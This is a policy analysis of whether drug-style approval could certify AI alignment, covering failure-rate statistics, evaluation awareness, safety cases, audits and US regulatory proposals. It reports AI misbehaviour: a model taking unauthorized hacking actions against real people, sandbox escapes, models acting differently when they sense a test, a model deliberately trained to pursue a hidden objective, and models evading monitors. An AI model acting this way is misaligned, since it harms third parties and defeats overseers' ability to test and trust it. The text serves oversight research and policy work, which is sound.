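Even an agency that resisted all pressure from companies and politicians would need a way to find out whether an AI system is aligned. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell asked what had made approval workable for drugs, and whether the same conditions held for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. In summary, the conditions are an identifiable product, identifiable firms, tests that measure known risks, testing and development that the regulator can see, and rules it can enforce. They thought AI probably did not meet these conditions yet but might later.

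### How well AI meets the conditions for drug approval

A drug's active molecule is the same in every pill, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. An AI model is less uniform, because people can retrain it, connect it to new tools or build it into other software. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to organizations Anthropic has vetted. A regulator would have to decide whether these are one product or two.

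It would also have to decide when approval is needed. A drug that stays on the shelf is harmless, but a developer can use a model internally long before selling it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its August assessment of the dangers from its own models, argues that misaligned behavior is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. If that is right, approval before sale would come too late to address the larger risk. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for instance before a large training run.

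The firms are easier to identify, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But training methods are getting more efficient, and anyone with enough computing power can alter a model once its developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). The business that offers a model to the public may also not be its developer, and may know too little about the model to test it properly.

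Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the most important obstacle is the lack of tests for well-defined risks. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so reviewers know how to measure it and what it leads to. People can name some possible AI disasters but cannot estimate their probabilities, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Red teamers try to provoke bad behavior from AI systems, but they mostly try things they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests of housing finance before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

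Developers now publish hundreds of pages of test results, but the final judgment is still informal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Reviewing the company's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that such ratings are ultimately a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low. FDA reviewers use judgment too, but they usually have an estimated effect to judge, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can say how much more risk "low" means than "very low".

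Outsiders also see much less of alignment testing than of drug testing. A drug company must notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the doctors and hospitals running the trial also know about it. An AI developer can test privately and decide what to report. It may invite outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and say it was based solely on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but for its ability to do AI research, not for alignment, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Banks get far closer scrutiny, with American agencies employing more than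 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

The rules might be enforceable at home, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center owners could notice an unreported attempt. Models trained abroad are a bigger problem. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs, because harm from AI can spread across borders. They cite one encouraging precedent from drug regulation, where Europe began with looser rules than the United States and moved toward the stricter standard.

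They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules first, as the United States did between the drug laws of 1906 and 1962. Those lessons came partly from disasters such as the elixir sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 and thalidomide. They acknowledge that this way of learning fails if nobody can recover from the first disaster.

### Approving applications instead of models

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval suits particular applications better than general models. A tool that looks for tumors in chest X-rays has one use, and a regulator can check its answers against later biopsies. A general model has so many uses that nobody can list its possible harms in advance. For general models, the institute suggests drawing on financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at least requiring developers to document their models so that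 others can evaluate the applications built on them.

It also proposes that companies prove their applications work. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but most AI policy has concentrated on harm and taken the benefits for granted. The criticism is good, but it is easier to act on for an X-ray tool than for a model that people use for many tasks, from homework to software.

The main reply is that a dangerous disposition belongs to the model, so every application built on the model may inherit it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it tried to get malicious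 code into software that real people used. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The paper also found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

The maker of an X-ray tool would have no reason to test for this. If regulators looked only at applications, they might approve hundreds of such tools without anybody checking for a flaw they all shared.

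A model may misbehave only in certain settings, which Anthropic's report calls context-dependent misalignment, so testing only the model isn't enough either. It is probably best to test the model for dangerous dispositions and then test each important application in its own setting.

### What an alignment application would have to claim

A company can't apply to the FDA for a verdict that its drug is "good". It has to say what the drug does, for whom and at what dose. An application for a verdict on alignment would need to be just as specific, and would have to state:

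- the exact version of the model, with its tools, standing instructions and safeguards
- the uses it covers, such as writing software under human review
- whose wishes take priority when the developer and the user want different things
- which behaviors count as failures, and how serious each one is
- the highest rate at which each kind of failure would occur, and the evidence for that rate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* is the closest thing to such a document so far. It makes numbered claims, including that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons it could be wrong, such as that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. But its headline claims use words like "unlikely" and "low" instead of rates, so it would be hard to check later whether they were correct.

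Failure rates are easy to estimate when failures are frequent. If a tester runs a model 10,000 times and sees no failures, the tester can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (the rule of three). A popular model might have a million uses a day, and at that rate it could fail up to about 300 times a day. The table shows how many runs without a failure are needed to support stronger claims at that level of use.

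| Most failures the claim allows | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 3,000 |
| 1 a day | 3 million |
| 1 a century | 110 billion |

Three million runs may well be feasible for short tasks. At $1 each, they would cost $3 million, much less than a pivotal drug trial. Testing on this scale could work for mistakes that are annoying or expensive, such as a coding assistant deleting the wrong file. But no realistic number of runs is enough for a failure that must not happen even once a century.

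These figures assume that the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If the model behaves differently in tests, or the tests leave out situations that come up in practice, 10,000 runs without a failure don't show that the failure rate in use is below 3 in 10,000, or below any other number.

### A product that can recognize the test

In drug trials, researchers hide from patients and doctors who is getting the drug, because their expectations can affect the results. The drug's chemical action doesn't depend on whether the person taking it is in a trial. An AI model might behave differently if it detected that it was being tested, so an alignment test must be hidden from the model itself.

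It is getting harder to test a model without its recognizing the test. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Considering the possibility doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but Anthropic's own audit, which examined the model's internal activity, found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for its earlier model Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports both of the audit figures and complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

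The effect on a failure rate can be large. Suppose a model fails only when it doesn't suspect a test. Let t be the share of test runs in which it has no suspicion, and u the share of real uses in which it has none. After n clean runs, the failure rate in real use could be as high as about

(3/n) × (u/t).

If the model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and 10% of real uses, t is 0.1 and u is 0.9. The limit after 10,000 clean runs is then nine times higher, at 2,700 failures a day instead of 300. If the model suspects a test in every test run, t is zero and the clean runs put no limit on failures in use.

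This calculation assumes that suspicion makes a model behave better, but suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had reasoned that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this excuses the model, because it frequently attacked even in situations where it told them, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

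Good behavior on a test is much weaker evidence about alignment than bad behavior. If an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 90% of the time because it recognizes the test, a pass should raise a listener's confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to only about 53%. A failure would show that the model is misaligned.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind, but that Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of being evaluated. In November, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 was also less likely to break out of the restricted environments used in controlled tests. This is good news if the model behaves the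 same way outside the tests.

### Good test behavior as a surrogate

Even if a model never recognized a test, its test behavior would be only a surrogate endpoint for its behavior in use, a problem also found in drug trials. To validate an alignment test as well as LDL cholesterol has been validated, researchers would need both test scores and reliable records of behavior in use for a good number of models. But there are few frontier models, and the most serious failures are too rare to show up in most of their records.

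Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, which suggests that their tests measure something real. But this agreement doesn't establish how often a model with a given score will misbehave in actual use.

A surrogate can also become unreliable once developers aim at it. If a company trains a model on situations similar to the tests, the model may learn to behave well in those situations without changing much elsewhere. A drug would do something similar if it lowered cholesterol readings by interfering with the laboratory equipment. Carpenter and Ezell mention this danger and a simpler one, that test questions leak into the training data.

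AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. The experts disagreed about whether "honeypots", staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. These scenarios are among the main tests of alignment, so the field hasn't settled what counts as its equivalent of an adequate and well-controlled study.

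### A product that keeps changing

Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. The FDA usually takes about ten months to review a drug application. A regulator working at that pace would still have been reviewing Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic replaced it.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 was much faster, but its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot of the model. A company can also change a model's behavior without retraining it, by giving it different instructions or access to a customer's email. Instructions and access were a cause of the incidents in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real computer systems during tests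 built by an outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem when a company changes a pill's coating or moves production to another factory. They can often accept a small study showing that the same amount of the drug still reaches the blood. Nobody has a similar measurement to show that two versions of a model are equally aligned. A regulator could require a standard set of tests after every change and a full review after large ones, but it would need a way to tell which changes are large. New tools probably matter more than a modest update to the weights, because a tool such as email gives the model a new way to do harm.

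### Failures that all copies share

When a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the cases are scattered among patients with different bodies. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so something that makes one copy fail may make the others fail too.

A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 can therefore mean very different things. If failures are independent, a model with a million uses a day will fail about 300 times a day, and people will soon notice. But a model could have the same average if it failed in all million uses on 3 days in 10,000, about once every nine years, and worked perfectly on all the others. A tester who ran that model 10,000 times in one ordinary week would see no failures, but would in effect have made only one observation.

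Shared weights also let a developer who finds a flaw correct every copy it runs, while a doctor can't undo the damage a drug has done to a patient. This only helps if somebody finds the flaw before it causes serious harm and the developer still controls the copies.

Unlike a drug trial, an alignment test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. The developer whose software Mythos 5 targeted, for example, was not part of the test.

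### Written safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power, companies can't let many disasters happen in order to learn from them, so they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, applies the idea to AI. A developer might argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try.

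This is the most promising way to support claims about failures too rare to count. An argument that a model has no access to any dangerous system doesn't depend on 110 billion test runs, and it gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

But a safety case is only as reliable as its assumptions. Suppose a company estimates a 2% chance that its model has a dangerous hidden aim and a 5% chance that its monitoring would miss a harmful attempt. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.1%. However, a model that can hide its aim from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitoring would miss half of that model's attempts, the risk is 1%, ten times as high.

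The monitoring is also getting harder. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. AISI added that developers cannot yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended. A safety case that relies on this year's monitoring may therefore not hold for next year's model.

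A reader can check whether the conclusion of a safety case follows from its claims, but will often need access to the company to check whether the claims are true. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's report is that the company has considered the right threats. Nobody can prove this, though a critic can disprove it by thinking of a serious threat the company missed.

### Examining a model's internals

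Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations instead of relying on what it does or writes. This could help detect evaluation awareness, because an internal signal of it may be present even when the model never mentions a test. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 came from this kind of investigation. Researchers can also suppress that signal and see whether the model then behaves worse, which is close to the measurement cheema wants.

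This is the equivalent of evidence about a drug's mechanism. The FDA gives such evidence more weight than it used to, but only alongside at least one good trial, because drugs that ought to work often don't. Researchers understand the workings of models less well than those of many drugs, so such evidence seems even less able to stand alone for models. Finding a signal linked to deception is a good reason to investigate, but researchers may fail to find one only because they looked for the wrong thing.

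AISI's report on oversight concludes that existing methods, including this one, largely work well for today's systems. It warns that they depend on features that future models may lack, such as internal representations that people can interpret. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and some of the decline could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure the features that oversight depends on.

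### Blind audits with planted aims

Any test for hidden aims needs a check on the testers, because a clean result is informative only if they can find a hidden aim when there is one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere designed such a check in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to do whatever it believed the automated scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even where those ratings were mistaken. For example, the model had learned that the systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong.

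Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three found the aim using the model's training data, its internals and conversations with it. The fourth could talk to the model but not see its weights or training data, and it didn't find the aim. A regulator with only an ordinary customer's access might fail in the same way.

This gives auditors a track record that outsiders can check, which Goldman considers the best sign of expertise. It also makes a clean audit easier to interpret. If 10% of models have a hidden aim, and auditors catch 75% of those models and never raise a false alarm, then a model that passes the audit has a 2.7% chance of having a hidden aim.

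With only four teams, however, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the exercise couldn't measure false alarms or how well auditors do with other aims. Repeating it with dozens of models, including some with nothing planted in them, would address both problems. It wouldn't resolve two other doubts, that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident and that a more capable model might hide its aim better.

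### Staged release and incident reports

Drug companies test a new drug on a few people before testing it on many, and an AI developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a small group first. Because these early users are doing real work, the developer can see how the model behaves in actual use and not only in tests. If 1,000 people each use a model 100 times a day for 30 days without a failure, the developer can infer from those 3 million uses that the failure rate is at most about one in a million, at least for similar users and tasks.

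That is true only if someone notices every failure. If users and monitors catch one failure in ten, a model with no reported failures in 3 million uses could still be failing up to about ten times per million uses. Regulators miss an even larger share of serious drug reactions, but AI developers can keep complete records of what their models do and search them afterward.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows that this can be powerful but can easily go wrong. In July 2026 the company reported three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which also involved internet access. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

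Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the four incidents among them don't show that its failure rate is low. In AISI's exercise, where Mythos 5 had the opportunity, it took unauthorized actions in about one run in five. Incident reports should likewise state how often a model was in a position to do harm, not just how often people used it.

Staged release is least useful for the failures that matter most. A model that fails only in rare circumstances may pass every stage, and a failure could be catastrophic even at an early stage. A regulator also loses some leverage once a product is on sale. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA is much better at keeping drugs off the market than at acting against them later, as with Vioxx. A company releasing an AI model should therefore need permission for each stage, and should have to show what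 happened at one stage before beginning the next.

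## Who could issue an approval for AI and whether the public could trust it

No federal law in the United States requires a risk evaluation before a company releases an AI model, though people have been proposing an FDA for AI for about a decade.

### The idea of an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would deal badly with harm from complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that could keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers showed that they were safe and effective. The idea got much more attention in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. At the same hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies released AI widely.

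The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress, would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed having the Department of Energy run the reviews instead. Their bill would have required developers of the largest systems to take part before putting them on the market, or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Neither bill became law.

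Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, discussed FDA-style approval for AI on a podcast on October 6, 2026, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). He said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement, according to the Chinese news report *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026). Another Chinese report, *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), adds that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for American senators that Hinton attended. A week after the podcast, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) described an open letter in which the scientists asked for such a regulator and for AI security breaches to be made public.

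Hinton wants companies to prove that their models are safe before release, so that the public doesn't have to prove harm afterward. But this works only if people agree on what counts as proof, and they don't agree on what would prove alignment because nobody has yet validated a test of it.

### What the US government did in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical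 infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

These tests measure what a model can do, not what it would choose to do. Whether a model is "covered" depends on how good it is at hacking, regardless of how well aligned it is. The order also sets no pass mark for release and explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so even a developer that cooperates fully doesn't receive anything like an approval, let alone a certificate of alignment.

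Ten days later, on June 12, the government took a model off the market by another route. It issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone.

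Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, that the directive did not follow from a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told officials who had not taken part in the government's earlier testing. Anthropic said that other officials had tested the model and assured the company that Fable was safe. The government gave verbal evidence for the directive but no expert report.

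Fable returned a few weeks later with tighter safeguards that send more requests to weaker models. The government didn't explain why it had lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. He asks whether the administration was harder on Anthropic because the company had fallen out with the Department of War. There may have been a good technical reason for treating the two models differently, but customers had no way to find out.

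### A testing framework that nobody can read

The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework by the start of August. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) confirms that it covers cybersecurity. An official gave CBS News no other details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), and the framework was still unpublished five weeks later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

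The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text of the US government's secret AI evaluation framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government produced 132 pages of records that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

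On October 30 the government refused to release the framework, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework, and another 28 named the trusted partners that could use a covered model early. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

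It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would help hackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But the government could still publish the rules, as the FDA does when it explains what makes a trial adequate and well controlled. It could at least tell the public what a developer has to submit, who reviews it and what happens if a model does badly.

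Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mostly big companies have read the rules, and that open-source developers were largely left out.

Another problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu warns that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. That would make errors less likely, but most people would still have to take the result on trust.

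### A government examiner

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests models that developers submit voluntarily. Sexton considers two options, one of which is that Congress could make this testing mandatory and let CAISI block a release. CAISI could easily use classified information, and the public would know whom to blame for a bad decision.

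CAISI would need far more money. Its budget is $15 million, less than a hundredth of the $1.76 billion that the FDA's drug review program cost in fiscal 2025. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. If CAISI reviewed 20 models a year, $100 million would provide $5 million per model, compared with $750,000 under its current budget. The three million test runs in the earlier example, at a dollar each, would cost $3 million, which only the larger amount would cover.

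The White House could also put political pressure on CAISI, as it reportedly did to the FDA over e-cigarettes, because CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire. Sexton acknowledges this risk and wants decisions to block a model to be temporary and reversible, and evaluations to be "as transparent as practicable". These aims are sensible, but "practicable" is a loose standard, and he doesn't describe an appeals process.

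### Licensed private auditors

Sexton's other option is to have private companies do the checking. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would have the Commerce Department license such companies as independent verification organizations. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

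The bill focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve a model helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The auditors would therefore have to consider the worst failures of alignment, but a model could deceive its users every day without meeting the definition.

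The auditor judges whether a developer's precautions are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh the catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's comparison of benefits and risks. The process would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the auditor sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems.
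3. The auditor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If the auditor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer can challenge it in federal court in Washington.

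Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Because reports would come every six months, a developer could release and replace a model between two of them. The Act would therefore create regular inspections with an emergency stop, rather than approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense.

The auditors' independence is also doubtful, because developers would choose and pay them. Drug companies pay the FDA too, but they can't switch to another regulator. Suppose there are five licensed auditors and each has an independent 20% chance of overlooking a particular flaw. If a developer has to use one chosen at random, the chance that the flaw is overlooked is 20%. If the developer can try all five, the chance that at least one overlooks it is 67%.

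The bill would make such switching hard to hide, since the government would have the earlier reports. It would also require auditors to disclose their funding, and the government could revoke an auditor's license for clearing a developer with inadequate precautions. Auditors could still become lenient to attract clients, even if no developer asked them to. Having the government assign auditors would remove most of that incentive, even if developers still paid for the audits.

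The bill also protects a licensed auditor from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries that the auditor caused through willful misconduct. This protection might persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but it removes one reason to do the work carefully.

| | Current framework | Mandatory review by CAISI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government | The government | The developer |
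| Who decides | The NSA director decides which models are covered | CAISI decides whether to allow release | The auditor reports problems, and the secretary of commerce can suspend a model |
| What is public | Almost nothing | As much as is "practicable" | A summary and a redacted report at least twice a year |
| Who can appeal | Nobody, since the order creates no enforceable rights | Not yet specified | The developer, to the secretary and then to a court |

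Only developers can appeal in any of these systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a researcher who thought an auditor had been too lenient could complain, and the Commerce Department could order a new assessment, but the bill doesn't require the department to respond. The FDA's public advisory committees at least allow outsiders to speak before the agency decides.

### Illinois and the Future of Life Institute

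Illinois has gone further than Congress. Its Senate Bill 315, which became law in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers hire and pay the auditors, the audits will raise the same doubts as the federal proposal. An annual audit can show whether a company generally does what it promises, which would help outsiders decide how much to believe the company's own test results. But it can't serve as a verdict on a particular model when the company releases several a year.

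A federal law might block the Illinois audits before they begin. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside audits, though the word "new" makes it arguable whether this covers the Illinois law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would not override the Illinois law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall.

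The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute published on December 4, 2026, comes closest to Hinton's proposal. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the requirement applies before use, it could also cover models that a developer never sells. The institute's summary doesn't identify who would pay for the tests, decide on the results or hear appeals, details that will largely determine whether the testing is independent in practice.

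All of these plans depend on someone knowing how to do the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, argues that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection applies at least as strongly to alignment, and hiring more auditors won't solve the problem if they all use the same misleading test.

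### The case against approval

Delay would probably do more damage in AI than in medicine, because a frontier model may be out of date by the end of a ten-month review. People would lose the model's benefits during the review, including its help in finding security flaws before criminals do. As with drugs, few would know what they had missed. Sexton concedes that the FDA can take years over some decisions, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia.

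Approval could also protect large companies from competition. If it cost anything like Hinton's billion dollars, the biggest developers could afford it and most start-ups could not. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by requiring independent verification only of the largest developers. But as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build dangerous models too, and the exemption may leave those models unverified.

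The Cato Institute argues that officials who can decide when a model is safe enough will probably punish companies they dislike, much as the FDA could impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. The disputes over the FDA in 2025 and 2026 make this concern credible. Allen, who wants rigorous testing, shares it and notes that the current administration has already retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology.

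Cato also warns that the risk of retaliation is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. This objection has no real equivalent in drug regulation, because drugs don't produce speech. A chatbot can explain why a policy failed or help someone write a speech against it. If the law allowed a regulator to refuse models that were "unsafe" or "misaligned" in some general sense, officials could treat answers they disliked as evidence of misalignment. The definition of alignment makes this worse, because it refers to what developers and users intend, and an official might want to add the government's aims.

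A narrow legal standard would help. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths, serious injuries or enormous damage, so it would be hard to stretch to cover political opinions. But a regulator that could only consider catastrophes could not tell the public whether a model was honest or reliable, which is much of what people would want to know.

Supporters of approval reply that the government can already stop a release, but without rules. Sexton writes that a standing veto over which models reach the market is "already the status quo", and the Fable 5 suspension supports him. Congress could pass a law requiring evidence, equal treatment and published reasons, none of which Anthropic got in June.

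Cato largely agrees about the facts. It calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" that is in some ways worse than a formal one, and credits the FDA with an established process for making decisions on technical grounds. It still opposes FDA-style approval, but wants Congress to define the risks that justify intervention and to provide checks on the officials who intervene. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a developer needs permission to release a model or the government needs a reason to stop it.

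Sexton's argument works only if the new rules replace the old discretion. If Congress created an approval process but left export controls available for the same purpose, a developer could win approval and still lose its model to a sudden directive. The FRONTIER Act would address this by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could cite a different reason, but would have to defend it in court. Other approval schemes would benefit from the same provision.

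### How an AI regulator could earn a track record

A new AI regulator would have no record of being right, even if its rules were good. The FDA earned much of its reputation by withholding approval of thalidomide, because Americans could see the harm the drug had done in other countries. An AI regulator would rarely have such a clear comparison. Developers usually release a model in many countries at once, and a country that refused a model could still be harmed if someone abroad used it to attack computers there.

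The Fable 5 suspension provided no comparison, because the model went offline everywhere and nobody could see what it would have done during those weeks. Even if it has been harmless since its return, the new safeguards may have removed a serious danger, or there may never have been one. The public cannot tell which is true, so it can learn almost nothing from the suspension about the government's judgment.

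AI incidents have already created demand for regulation, as the elixir poisonings did in 1937. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. Within days two members of Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous models (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and others cited the summer's incidents as grounds for mandatory independent evaluations.

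An incident shows only that something went wrong. A regulator would gain credit from it only if the regulator had warned about that model beforehand, and not about most others. Goldman values this kind of evidence most.

A regulator might not need many cases to show that its warnings are better than guesses. Suppose it examines ten models before release and publicly names the three it considers riskiest. A year later, three of the ten have been involved in serious incidents. If the regulator had only been guessing, it would have had a 1 in 120 chance of naming exactly those three. Naming at least two of them would be much less impressive, since the chance of doing that by guessing is 18%.

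A fair test would require all ten models to go on sale and see similar use, so it would suit moderate harms better than catastrophic ones. If the regulator restricted the three riskiest models, they might cause no incidents even if the warning was right. The public would also have to learn about every serious incident and which model was involved. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report such incidents within 72 hours, but confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymous totals, which outsiders could not compare with anyone's predictions. The open letter from Hinton and other scientists seems right to ask for public disclosure, though some details may have to wait until the developer has fixed the flaw.

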